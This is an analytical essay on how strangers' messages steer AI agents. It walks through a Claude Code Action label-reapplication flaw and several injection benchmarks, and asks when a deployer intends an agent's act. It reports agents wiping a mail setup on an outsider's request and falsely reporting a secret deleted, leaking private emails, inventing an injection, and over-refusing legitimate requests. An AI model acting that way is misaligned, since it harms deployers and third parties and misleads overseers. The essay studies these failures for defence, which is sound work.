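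The software was Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's Claude model on GitHub. According to Microsoft (2026), it interprets the event that started it, fetches the relevant issue, builds the model's instructions and starts the agent. Putting a particular label on an issue can start it. GitHub projects can give people a "triage" role, which lets them comment on issues and manage labels but not change the code. If a label alone were enough to start a run with write access, anyone in that role could start one.

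Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes two controls in the software. It checked whether the person who applied the label had write access, and it left out any comment written or edited after the run was triggered. A change note in the *Claude Code Action* repository explains that without this cutoff, a person could wait for a maintainer to approve a run and then slip something into the discussion before the model read it.

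Both controls worked as designed, but they relied on different events. The software checked write access using the notice GitHub had sent when the maintainer applied the label. It took the cutoff time from the issue's history, using the most recent time anyone had applied a label with that name. These were usually the same event, but a triage collaborator could create a newer one by removing and reapplying the label.

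CodeAnt tested the flaw with this sequence:

- At 09:59, the issue already contains a task written by a maintainer.
- At 10:01, the maintainer applies the label, which authorizes a run.
- At 10:02, the triage collaborator posts a comment containing a value of their own choosing.
- At 10:03, the collaborator removes the label and applies it again.

The maintainer's run should have ignored the 10:02 comment, which didn't exist when the maintainer approved the run. But if the software looked up the history after 10:03, it found the collaborator's label event and moved the cutoff from 10:01 to 10:03, which made the comment old enough to include.

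CodeAnt repeated the test with small changes to check that the second label event was responsible.

| What happens | Write-access check | Cutoff | The 10:02 comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collaborator tries to start a run directly | Fails | None | Not read | No changes |
| Only the maintainer applies the label | Passes | 10:01 | Excluded | No file created |
| The collaborator later applies a different label | Passes | 10:01 | Excluded | No file created |
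| The collaborator later reapplies the same label | Passes, for the maintainer | 10:03 | Included | File saved to the repository |
| The same, but the software accepts only the maintainer's label events | Passes, for the maintainer | 10:01 | Excluded | No file created |

In the test, the agent's task was to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file and save it to the repository. The collaborator's comment contained such a value but no instructions, so this wasn't prompt injection. The agent did what the maintainer had asked, using material the maintainer had never had a chance to see. A model that always ignored strangers' instructions would have done the same.

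The test used a local repository, made-up credentials and a stand-in for the live model service. It gives strong evidence about which comments the software let through and what the run had permission to do, but weaker evidence about how a live model would handle an odd-looking value. CodeAnt also sells security tools, though Anthropic confirmed the flaw and rated its severity 7.5, or "high". That score isn't directly comparable with EchoLeak's 7.5, which comes from an older version of the scale.

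Jha gives several reasons why the flaw wasn't "critical". The project had to use labels to start runs with write access, and the attacker needed the triage role, so a stranger couldn't exploit it. The attacker also had to reapply the label before the software looked up the history, and the maintainer's task had to be one that the new material would affect.

CodeAnt concludes that the event that authorizes a run must also determine what the run is allowed to read. GitHub gives every event its own identifier and records who caused it, so the software could have kept track of the maintainer's event. Ignoring other people's label events would block this attack, as the last row of the table shows, but Jha doesn't consider it a complete fix. For example, if the maintainer took the label off and put it back at 10:05, the first run could still use the later cutoff. Anthropic's developers had already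 applied the stricter rule to issue titles. According to another change note in the *Claude Code Action* repository, the model gets the title as it stood when the trigger occurred.

CodeAnt reported the flaw on August 5, 2026, and Anthropic confirmed it on August 13. No fixed version had been confirmed as of August 24, according to Jha and to Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug*, CodeAnt's other account of the finding. Anthropic may have fixed it since, and Jha advises users to check with the company. In the meantime, projects can restrict who can apply the label and have someone review whatever the agent produces.

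### Three verdicts instead of one

It would be misleading to attribute the run in CodeAnt's test to the maintainer alone or the collaborator alone. Calling it the maintainer's run hides that someone else chose the value in the file, while calling it the collaborator's suggests that the collaborator got past the write-access check, which in fact worked.

We can be more exact by judging timing, content and authorization separately. The maintainer chose when the run happened and what its task was, the collaborator supplied the crucial material, and the run used permission the maintainer had given for a discussion ending at 10:01. In EchoLeak, an employee started the run with an ordinary question, an outsider supplied instructions that changed what the agent did, and the agent relied on the employee's access throughout.

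The three verdicts also rest on different evidence. The shop's owner could learn who controlled the timing from the trigger's log, and whose permission the agent used from the payment service's records. To learn who supplied the words that led to a refund, the owner would also need a copy of what the model read, labeled with who wrote each part. In CodeAnt's test, the records of who started the run and whose approval it had would both point to the maintainer, who would look like the only person involved.

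Problems with timing, content and authorization also point to different fixes. Microsoft would not have prevented EchoLeak by making employees confirm every question they put to Copilot, because timing was not the problem. A stricter write-access check would not have helped in the CodeAnt case, because the maintainer would have passed it.

A possible drawback is that everyone can use a split verdict as an excuse. The shop's owner could say that the customer wrote the email, and the customer could reply that the owner's agent paid out the money. Both would be right, but the owner would still have to explain why a stranger's email could lead to a payment from the shop's account, and a dishonest customer would still have to explain what the email said. If somebody has to bear the loss, we need a further rule for weighing the three answers.

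A single run may also need more than one set of verdicts. Suppose a daily digest agent reads twenty emails and forwards a file because of something in one of them. The deployer's schedule explains the timing of the whole run, but only one sender influenced the forwarding, even though the other nineteen emails were also in the model's input.

### "Do what the message asks"

Content and authorization are easiest to tell apart when the deployer has given the agent a definite job. Suppose the shop's owner instead tells the agent only to do what the message asks. Because the owner has approved whatever senders write, a customer who asks for a refund seems to decide both what the agent does and what it has permission to do. It's hard to see how the two could still be separate.

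One reply is that the instruction doesn't change whose access the agent has. A customer who asks for 500 dollars still won't get it, because the refund tool rejects anything over 50. If the same customer sends the same email to another shop, whose agent has the same one-line instruction but no refund tool, the customer will get no refund. Content and authorization must therefore be distinct, since only the authorization differs between the two cases.

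Hardy's compiler is a good precedent because Tymshare wanted it to write debugging information to whatever file the customer chose, and no one had programmed it to refuse any particular choice. Hardy still found the fault by asking whose permission the compiler had used to overwrite the billing records.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. An agent's permission normally has two limits: what its login and tools make possible, and what the deployer has approved within that. The shop's agent can refund 40 dollars to anyone with an order, but the owner has approved refunds only for breakages. If the owner instead tells the agent to do what the message asks, the second limit disappears. The sender then decides how the agent uses a permission that is still the owner's.

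A deployer who gives an agent this instruction is like someone who signs a blank check. Whoever fills in the amount decides how much to take, but the money comes from the signer's account. If the signer complains about the amount, we can fairly ask why they left it blank. The deployer likewise has a much weaker claim that any particular action was unauthorized.

But few deployers would mean the instruction literally. A shop owner who writes it is probably thinking of customers who want a refund or an address change, and would not want the agent to send one customer's address to another. Because the instruction's wording excludes nothing, we can say that such an action went beyond what the owner approved only by relying on what the owner can reasonably have meant.

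It also matters whether the deployer could have seen the messages. In CodeAnt's test, the maintainer let other people supply part of the content by telling the agent to copy a value from the discussion. But at 10:01 the discussion was a fixed set of comments that the maintainer could have read before applying the label, so there was a clear line between what the approval covered and what it didn't. There is no such line for the shop's owner, who approved the agent's instructions in March, before the messages they apply to had been written.

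Letting an agent do whatever a message asks does little harm when the agent has only the sender's permissions, as when a customer logs in to cancel their own order, because the agent has no one else's authority to misuse. It becomes dangerous when the agent runs on the deployer's credentials and anyone can write to it.

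## Whose intent the action carries

The agent used the owner's login to pay for the teapot, but that doesn't mean the owner intended this customer to have 32 dollars. The owner had never heard of the customer and had only a general intention to look after people whose goods arrive broken. A particular intention would be to pay this person this sum for this teapot, and only the customer had anything like that in mind that night.

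English marks the same difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I intend to walk home" can be about a single walk, while "I intend that I walk home" can only describe a general practice of getting home on foot. The owner's intention was of the second kind, and the question is whether such an intention, formed in March, can make a refund months later the owner's own action.

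### Policies and the acts that fall under them

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) explains how an intention formed at one time governs what a person does later. He treats intentions as parts of plans, which are usually incomplete. Someone who decides in May to visit their sister in July may not choose a flight until June. The visit still carries out the decision made in May, because planning normally leaves details for later.

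Some of these intentions are general, and Bratman calls them personal policies. After each meal, a diner whose policy is to tip 20 percent sees the bill, works out the figure and leaves the money without weighing the merits of tipping. Each tip is still fully the diner's own act. The diner can also make an exception for an insulting waiter without giving up the policy.

So it doesn't matter much that the owner wasn't thinking about refunds at 2 a.m. Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that intentions we have already formed should resist reconsideration, and stresses that we often leave them alone out of habit, without deliberating. But it does matter who applies the policy. The diner reads the bill and would notice anything odd, while the shop owner has a policy and a model decides which emails fall under it.

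A person can intend a payment without being there to apply the policy. A tenant who sets up a standing order at a bank means to pay the rent that goes out on the first of each month. But the tenant has fixed the landlord's account, the amount and the date, so the bank has nothing to decide. The shop's agent must still judge whether the complaint is about a breakage, whether to believe it, and whether to offer a new teapot instead.

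How much the agent has to decide depends on what the owner wrote. Suppose the instruction was only "answer customers". A refund, a replacement, a discount code and an apology would all be answers, so the instruction gives no reason to think the owner meant a refund in particular. But suppose the owner told the agent to refund any item that arrived broken, up to 50 dollars, if the shop sent it in the last 30 days. Anyone who knew that rule and the facts about the teapot could work out what to do.

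This suggests that a policy is specific enough to cover an act if a person who knew the policy and the facts could tell that it called for that act, without making a new choice about what the deployer wants. The policy can still leave details open. The owner needn't have chosen the wording of the apology, just as the traveler didn't have to choose a flight in May. OpenAI likewise expects its models, when working as agents, to fill in details their instructions leave open while carefully controlling side effects. But a policy isn't specific enough if it leaves open something the owner cares about, such as whether to trust a customer who sends no photograph.

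Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, thinks that theories of practical rationality should give intentions a far more modest role and restore the main role to actions. For the shop, we would then ask what the owner was doing rather than what the owner had in mind. The answer might be "running a shop that refunds breakages", which a person can do while asleep. This fits how people talk about businesses. But we would still have to decide which of the agent's acts belong to running the shop, which is much the same problem as deciding which ones the policy covers.

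### Three senders and one policy

The teapot email is the easy case because the sender and the owner both want the refund. The customer wants the money and the owner wants the customer to come back, so the refund can carry both intentions.

Even here, the refund could match the owner's policy by accident. The teapot might really be broken, but the agent might pay only because of a hidden instruction in the email. The owner would approve of the refund, but the agent would have paid even if the teapot were undamaged, so the policy had nothing to do with it. The refund carries the owner's intent only if the policy is part of the reason the agent paid.

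Suppose a student asks the agent for a 600-word homework essay on the history of the teapot. The owner told the agent to answer questions about tea and teapots, so it writes the essay, at a cost of a few cents. The owner has allowed this, in the sense that the instructions don't exclude it, but it would be strange to say that the owner *intended* the student to have an essay.

Bratman separates intending a result from merely expecting it. Someone who intends a result looks for means to bring it about and tries another if the first fails, which gives us a way to check for intent. The owner would find some other way to pay if the teapot refund bounced, but would do nothing if the essay got lost on its way to the student. The essay is therefore the student's project, even though it was done on the owner's account.

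The third sender asks for another customer's home address, supposedly to mail her a present. The owner never wrote a rule against this, probably because it didn't occur to them. If the agent sends the address, it uses the owner's access to carry out the sender's intent, which makes it a confused deputy.

After a loss, every owner has a reason to say they "would have" forbidden the action. Evidence from before the loss is therefore worth more, such as a privacy notice on the shop's website or an earlier request of the same kind that the owner turned down.

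An owner can also foresee a result without intending it. A shop that pays for breakages without demanding photographs expects to pay a few liars, and may prefer that loss to annoying everyone else. It doesn't follow that the owner intends the liars to be paid, since the owner would be glad if a payment to one of them bounced.

### An attack that nobody wrote

In a fourth kind of case, nobody wanted what happened. A developer writing for the software company madewithlove had an agent that read each personal email as it arrived, archived newsletters, and texted the developer's phone a short summary and the action it was taking. One Sunday it sent an alert about a prompt injection. The developer searched the inbox and found no such email. The only message from around that time confirmed a registration for an online conference about AI.

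The log of the run showed what had gone wrong. The model first looked for its email-reading script in the wrong folder. It then made more than 25 calls in about 90 seconds, many only to check that it could still run commands. When it found the script, it got the email as a file of about 52 kilobytes, but the software showed it only the first two kilobytes. That preview listed the body's size as zero, which is normal for an email in several parts, and ended before the part with the text.

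Email text often arrives encoded, so the model's next step was to decode it, but it had nothing to decode. It made up an email containing an injection, encoded it, ran it through a real decoder, and treated the output as a message from outside. The invented email named one of the developer's actual projects, which did not appear in the conference confirmation.

The developer describes only the false alert, and nothing in the account indicates that the agent did what the invented email asked. The log didn't include the model's reasoning, so it is uncertain why the model invented an attack. The developer suspects that training examples about email agents are full of injections, and that the warnings in the agent's own instructions made the model even more likely to invent one.

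The conference organizer started the run, and the developer had given the agent its access and its task, but neither supplied the attack. The developer wanted alerts about real attacks, so an alert was the right kind of action for that purpose. But this alert was about an email that didn't exist, and no one wanted that. If the agent had gone on to act on the invented request, a log of triggers would have shown a conference email followed by some damaging action, and a hasty investigator might have blamed the organizer.

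*Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes a service that scores each incoming message for hostile intent before an agent reads it. This could catch a fraudster, but it wouldn't have helped with the student with the homework, who has no hostile intent, or the developer, whose inbox held no hostile message. The developer recommends using ordinary code to check that the data going into the model has the expected form, and giving the model an explicit way to report that it doesn't have what it needs.

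### What developers tell their models about strangers' messages

Companies that train models publish rules about whose instructions the models should follow. The parties whose instructions they should follow are called principals. Models should treat what anyone else says only as information to take into account.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Other people, other AI agents, documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat instructions from them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't simply carry them out, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when deciding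 how to act on its principals' guidance.

OpenAI (2025) ranked the sources of instructions in more detail in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions (at the shop, the owner's), then the user's. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text come last and have no authority unless a higher-ranked source gives them some.

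OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version updates the ranking of instructions and adds a part on using context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to an earlier one, philosophically and in practice.

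Under the October 2025 rules, the authority of a customer's email depends on where the software puts it. The application labels each piece of text with a role before the model sees it, and OpenAI says the user role covers end users but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If the shop's software passes the email along as a plain user message, the customer has a user's authority. If the agent fetches the same email with a tool, as the madewithlove agent did, the customer has no authority. In Microsoft's order-desk exercise, the software pastes the supplier's email into the agent's instructions, so a stranger's words could look like the deployer's.

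To address this problem, OpenAI advises developers to mark untrusted text clearly, and tells the model to make its best guess at the boundaries if they haven't.

The difference in rank matters most when the owner has given no guidance. A model should honor a user's request unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts with it, whereas a request with no authority needs a higher-ranking instruction to support it. So the student's essay might be a legitimate order in one setup and only a suggestion in the other. But even a user can't count on getting everything the developer forgot to exclude. In one of OpenAI's examples, a recipe app's assistant should decline a user's request for sports news because it goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions.

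These are statements of what the companies want, and models don't always comply. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution.

### Obeying a request and taking it into account

An agent that obeys the teapot email pays 32 dollars because the customer asked for it. An agent that takes the email into account treats it as evidence that a customer has a broken teapot and wants a refund. It then looks up the order and pays because the owner's instructions call for refunds when goods arrive broken, though the two runs may look the same to an observer.

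The two agents act differently when the email changes. Suppose the customer asks for 45 dollars, although the teapot cost 32. The agent that obeys the email refunds 45, since the tool allows it. The other refunds 32, because the owner's policy is to refund the price, which is in the order record. Or suppose the customer asks the agent to leave the refund out of the shop's records. An agent applying the owner's policy would treat that request as a reason for suspicion.

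OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a developer sets up a spam filter for blog comments. One comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to any language model reading it that it isn't spam. The correct answer is still "spam".

A deployer can also hand over part of a decision. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company, Acme, forbids its customer service agent to offer free shipping. Acme gives the agent a customer's written preferences and tells it to use them for style only. In them, the customer asks for a thank-you phrase at the end of every reply and for any shipping discount they request. When the customer then asks for free shipping, the agent should refuse and end its reply with the phrase. OpenAI counts leaving out the phrase as a mistake too, because Acme had given the customer authority over style.

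When an agent takes a stranger's request into account, it uses the facts the stranger supplies and follows its deployer's policy in deciding what to do. The action can then carry the deployer's intent, even though the stranger's wish set it off. If the agent instead obeys the request, the action directly carries the stranger's intent, and the deployer has only made that possible.

### Did the owner mean it?

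The best argument that the owner meant the teapot refund is that someone can do a thing intentionally without having intended to do that specific thing. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that they can't hit both targets. They hit the first, and since they were trying to, they clearly hit it intentionally. But Bratman argues that they can't have intended to hit it, because by the same reasoning they would also have intended to hit the second, and a rational person doesn't intend two things that they know can't both happen.

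If a player can intentionally hit a target while intending only to hit one of the two, perhaps an owner can intentionally refund a teapot while intending only to refund breakages. We accept something like this whenever people delegate. A store's return policy, for example, still reflects management's wishes after the manager goes home. And an owner who takes credit for a hundred quick refunds has little basis for disowning another because it was embarrassing.

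I don't think the argument shows as much as it seems to. The player watches the missile and corrects its course, while the owner is in bed. The example shows that someone can do a thing intentionally without a particular intention to do it, but not that a general intention covers whatever the agent does. The owner may well have to answer for the hundred-and-first refund, but people often have to answer for things they didn't mean to do.

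The opposing argument starts from the model's role. When a person acts on their own policy, they hold the policy, recognize the occasion and can make an exception. Here the owner only held the policy. The refund also depended on how the model, whose choices the owner couldn't predict in detail, read an email the owner had never seen. On this view, the owner intended at most that there be refunds of this sort. Saying that the owner meant *this* refund describes what they might have intended if someone had woken them up.

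Someone who thinks the action carries the owner's intent can reply that a specific enough policy leaves nothing for an intention about the particular case to add. If the rule, the order record and the complaint all point to 32 dollars, the owner, if woken, would only say yes. The owner can also build in rough substitutes for the habits that make people stop and think, such as the 50-dollar cap or a rule that sends a second claim from the same address to a person.

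This reply works for the teapot, but only because the rule had already settled the matter. That the owner would probably have said yes isn't enough, since a traveler would say yes to a free upgrade without having intended to fly first class. If the only instruction is "answer customers", the reply has only the owner's imagined approval to rely on, so the argument against the owner's intent holds.

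### What the deployer would have to show

"The deployer meant this" can refer to a kind of action or to one particular action. Evidence that the deployer meant the kind of action is often easy to find, but showing that they meant the particular action usually requires evidence that a person looked at it.

The deployer would first have to produce the instructions in force when the run took place, and they would have to call for the action, not merely allow it. The record should also indicate that the agent acted on those instructions. At the shop, a log of the model looking up the order, finding the teapot and matching the price is good evidence of that. If the model reads the email and goes straight to the refund tool, the log is not good evidence, even if the amount is right.

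The next question is whether the deployer foresaw the result, because they can't intend a kind of result that they had no idea the agent could produce. Test runs with sample emails would help to establish foresight, as would a history of similar runs that the deployer knew about. But a deployer may foresee a result and dislike it, as with the people who make false claims for breakages. To show intent, we would also want some sign that the deployer was aiming at the result. Whether they would have tried again after a failure is a fair guide.

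Review can supply the particular intention that was missing. If the shop's owner reads a draft that offers this customer 32 dollars for a cracked teapot and presses "approve", the owner clearly meant to make that offer. But the approval covers only what the owner could see. If the screen shows the reply but not an address change the agent will make at the same time, the owner has approved only the reply. Eykholt and colleagues made the same objection to treating a tag on an issue as consent.

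Reviewing past runs gives weaker support. An owner who reviews the past week's refunds every Monday and leaves the rules unchanged has endorsed refunds of that kind, and so has some claim to intend the next one. Running the agent for months without ever opening the log gives an owner no such claim.

Automatic checks don't count as review in this sense. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose owners give them goals and use custom rules to define what they may do on their own. A separate check runs before the agent acts. A software check can make the agent follow the owner's policy more closely, but if that policy is vague, even a very strict check can't supply an intention the owner never formed.

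## How far strangers' messages steer agents in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to treat strangers' messages as information rather than orders. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to get agents to take orders from people other than their deployers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases, in most of which the agents failed, and five more in which the researchers didn't get what they wanted.

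### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source software with the half-hourly heartbeat. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated machine, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. The agents could run commands on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Each had one deployer, but the other participants could also message it.

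This setup was riskier than OpenClaw's developers recommend. They warn against giving untrusted people access to an agent through channels like Discord, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge in a later web version of the paper that they didn't follow this security advice.

In the first case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then mentioned on a public channel that there was a secret, so the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash suggested a "nuclear" option of resetting the whole email account. It asked the researcher twice to confirm, then wiped the mail setup on its own machine. Ash's deployer, Chris, wrote "You broke my toy" and had to reinstall the mail setup. The email was still in the online mailbox, although Ash had reported that the secret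 was gone.

Ash asked for confirmation before doing something destructive, as a careful assistant should, but asked the researcher, who had nothing to lose, instead of Chris, who owned the mail setup.

In the second case, people with no authority over the agents made requests of them. Doug and Mira complied with most of what one researcher asked, including listing, creating and transferring files and running other commands, though the researcher gave no good reason for the requests. When another researcher asked to arrange a meeting with Doug's deployer, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but gave away the deployer's private email address while refusing.

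A researcher complained to the agent Ash about missing emails, turned down every solution it offered, accused it of violating privacy, and said time was running out. Ash then handed over a list of 124 emails with their senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of the emails, Ash supplied nine emails between other people.

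In the third case, Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted emails containing a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused when an outsider asked for the Social Security number, but when the outsider asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it unredacted. It reacted to how sensitive the request sounded but did not check what its reply would reveal.

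### What the agents refused

The agents did resist some fairly elaborate attempts to manipulate them. One researcher tried to get an agent to pass hidden instructions on to other agents, using encoded text, a picture, and fake system settings. The agent worked out what the messages were for and refused. Another agent wouldn't send an email with a forged sender address, even after the researcher said it was only an exercise. Jarvis, which had readily complied with other requests about the mailbox, refused to change a bank account number in one of the stored emails.

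A researcher also emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real deployer and saying an impostor had taken over the deployer's accounts. Both rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the Discord account the impostor had supposedly stolen. If the story had been true, the impostor would have given the same reassuring answer.

In the last of these cases, a researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira moved it. Later, when their deployer reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries of what they had been doing. Doug read Mira's and warned that the researcher was trying the same thing on both of them, and Mira said it would stop carrying out such requests from the researcher.

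These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each, and they didn't record every attempt that failed. They also warn that a failed attempt doesn't prove much. Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's deployer before one succeeded. Although the worst of the three leaks and losses above happened with agents on Kimi K2.5, the study doesn't show which model was safer, because the researchers tried different things on different agents.

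### Whoever speaks most urgently

Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom the agent serves, whom it is dealing with, who else its actions could affect, and what it owes to each. An OpenClaw agent's instructions name its deployer, but the model cannot reliably verify who wrote a given message. They write that in practice, agents satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively".

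In another case, Ash had published several researchers' names without asking. One of those researchers kept rejecting Ash's remedies as inadequate until Ash agreed to leave the Discord server. Chris then told Ash that the server was its own, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

This fits the diagnosis, since the agent followed the latest speaker. But it would also fit an agent that ranks its deployer above everyone else and had not heard from him yet. Doug's refusals also suggest that the agents distinguished to some extent between their deployers and other people. The evidence therefore supports a slightly weaker conclusion than a complete lack of a stakeholder model: the agents could tell the difference, but a persistent or plausible stranger could often get them to ignore it.

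The agents were easy to steer partly because they started little work on their own. Most of their actions began with a human message, so what they did on a given day depended mainly on who wrote to them. Even when told to work independently, Ash kept asking for more detailed instructions. The agents could schedule jobs for themselves, but rarely did unless their deployers directed them to. Technical faults partly explain this, because scheduled jobs often failed to run before an upgrade on February 10, but the agents showed no more initiative afterward.

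### Harmless requests

Much of what Doug and Mira did for outsiders was harmless in itself. For example, a researcher asked one of them to help find a way to upload an image to the web. Nobody lost any data, but the researcher decided what the agent worked on, at the deployer's expense.

We can call this ordinary steering. In harmful steering, the stranger gets the agent to do something that harms the deployer or someone else. Ordinary steering is often what the deployer wants. The teapot customer steered the shop's agent toward a refund, and an agent that ignored such requests would be useless. But the deployers in the lab had no interest in their agents doing odd jobs for anyone who asked.

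The agents behave as if their rule were to do what people ask unless it looks harmful. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules about principals are much stricter, so an agent can break them without doing any damage.

The tests behind the success rates in the rest of the literature count only harmful results, so an agent that resisted every attack would score perfectly even if it spent all its time on harmless tasks for strangers.

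### Emails from supposed colleagues

Researchers estimate how often attacks work using benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that they can run on many models. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 cases set in five imaginary workplaces, such as a finance office and a medical clinic. In each case, a user works with the agent for up to 64 turns. Toward the end, the agent comes across malicious text in an email, a web page or a skill file (saved working instructions). Wei and colleagues ran every case three times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action.

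On OpenClaw, the email attacks succeeded in 45 percent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75 percent with GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. The software around the model also affected the success rate. When Wei and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Nanobot, a simpler program, the rate for emails rose to 62.5 percent.

In these emails, however, the attacker posed as one of the user's colleagues. Wei et al. report that agents always rejected requests from unknown addresses. They tested how the sender's apparent identity affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight cases, each containing five planted secrets. The agent leaked all 40 secrets when the workplace files identified colleagues by name and the names matched the senders of the emails, and 19 when job titles replaced the names.

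The apparent sender's seniority helped less than one might expect. In one case, a request seemingly from the company's treasurer worked, while one seemingly from the higher-ranking chief financial officer failed. Wei and colleagues conclude that it matters more whether the apparent sender would plausibly make the request.

The shop's agent can't reject every unknown sender, because nearly all its customers write from addresses it has never seen and its instructions are to help them.

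There are also reasons to think 45 to 75 percent is too high for an ordinary outsider. Wei and colleagues revised their attacks over several rounds until they worked. In one email attack, they also had to plant matching false information in several of the workplace's own files, which a stranger with only an email address couldn't do. The long conversations also made the agents more vulnerable, and an agent that starts afresh with each email has no such history. In a sample of eight financial cases, cutting the conversation from 64 turns to 10 lowered the attacks' success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 77.5 to 50 percent.

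### Two percent by email, every time by chat

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a real server with working test accounts for email and chat, and a wallet holding a small amount of cryptocurrency. Its 169 cases covered five harmful goals, including sending out private files, switching off the server's firewall and transferring money.

Of the 50 email attacks, one succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and ten succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex. The other three models fell between them. But all 15 group chat attacks succeeded against all five models, even though the attacker only posted a message that mentioned the agent and asked for the harmful action.

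Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in OpenClaw's code. The software gave the model every group chat message under the same "user" label as the deployer's own messages, but labeled email contents as tool output. OpenAI's rules give these two labels very different authority, so a model could follow a stranger's chat message and ignore the same words in an email without being inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues consider the labels one of the main causes. The comparison is imperfect because the emails used ten kinds of disguise that the chat messages did not, but leaving out the disguises seems unlikely to have made the chat attacks more persuasive.

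The two channels also differed in who could start the agent. Any member of the chat group could start it by mentioning it. The emails had no effect until the user asked the agent to check the last five and reply, so the attacker controlled some of the content of the run but not its timing.

Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for suspicious text and a check on each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the two defenses stopped every attack and interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in a separate set of ordinary tasks. The result is promising, but the team had written some of the rules with these attacks in mind.

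### Instructions that outlast the message

A stranger's influence can outlast the run. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to save a link to a set of rules for the Discord server. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later used them to get Ash to remove people from the server.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, studied this sort of attack on a larger scale. They used a language model to write attacks, along with the files and websites needed to test them, and selected 330 cases. In 150, the attack uses outside material to try to get the agent to save a malicious instruction in its memory, its standing instructions or its skill files. Another 150 start with such an instruction already saved and test whether it leads to harm during a later task. With OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded an average of 65.7 percent of the time at the saving stage and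 69.2 percent at the later stage, across four models.

The remaining 30 cases are simpler attacks that take effect in the same session. When Li and colleagues ran them on two coding agents, seven succeeded against OpenAI's Codex and five against Anthropic's Claude Code.

These figures don't measure the chance that a typical attack will work, because Li and colleagues first tried each attack on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and kept those that succeeded. Only about a fifth of the attacks at the saving stage passed this test. The 65.7 percent is therefore a success rate among attacks that had already worked at least once. On AgentDojo, an older and widely used benchmark, attacks on two of the same models succeeded no more than 1 percent of the time.

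Li and colleagues also found that improving safety can make agents less useful. SeClaw, a program designed for security, cut the attack success rate at the saving stage to 13 percent, but agents using it finished only 52.8 percent of their legitimate tasks, compared with 78.5 percent on OpenClaw.

### Newer models

Newer models resist many of the older attacks. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3. The attacker was another AI model that talked to a personal agent over many turns, pretended to be someone such as the user's wife, and backed up its story with forged pictures, documents and websites. An attack succeeded if the agent lost money or leaked sensitive information.

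Across 608 tasks, attacks succeeded 7.1 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 34.5 percent against GPT-5.6-Sol, the lowest and highest rates of the seven models. But Claude Opus 5 also refused 32.1 percent of legitimate requests, and a shop would probably rather lose some money to fraud than turn away that many honest customers. Adding five safety rules to GPT-5.6-Sol's instructions cut the attack success rate on the Chinese-language tasks from 34.8 to 10.8 percent, so the deployer's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model.

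Attacks also succeed more often when their goal is close to what the user wanted. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that aim at a fixed, unrelated goal with attacks that push the agent toward a wrong result close to the user's request. At the shop, an unrelated goal would be getting the agent to send out the customer list, and a nearby one would be getting it to refund 45 dollars for a 32-dollar teapot. On AgentDojo, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8 percent of the time on the first attempt, and those with nearby goals 13.7 percent. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.7 and 3.4 percent.

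Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three cases that used nearly identical web pages. The agent spotted the trick when the page told it to change a record, but when the page merely stated something false, the agent passed it on as fact. Three cases aren't many, but they point to a limit of the rule that agents should treat strangers' words only as information. An agent can follow that rule and still act on a lie, unless it checks the claim against something the stranger doesn't control, such as a shop's order records.

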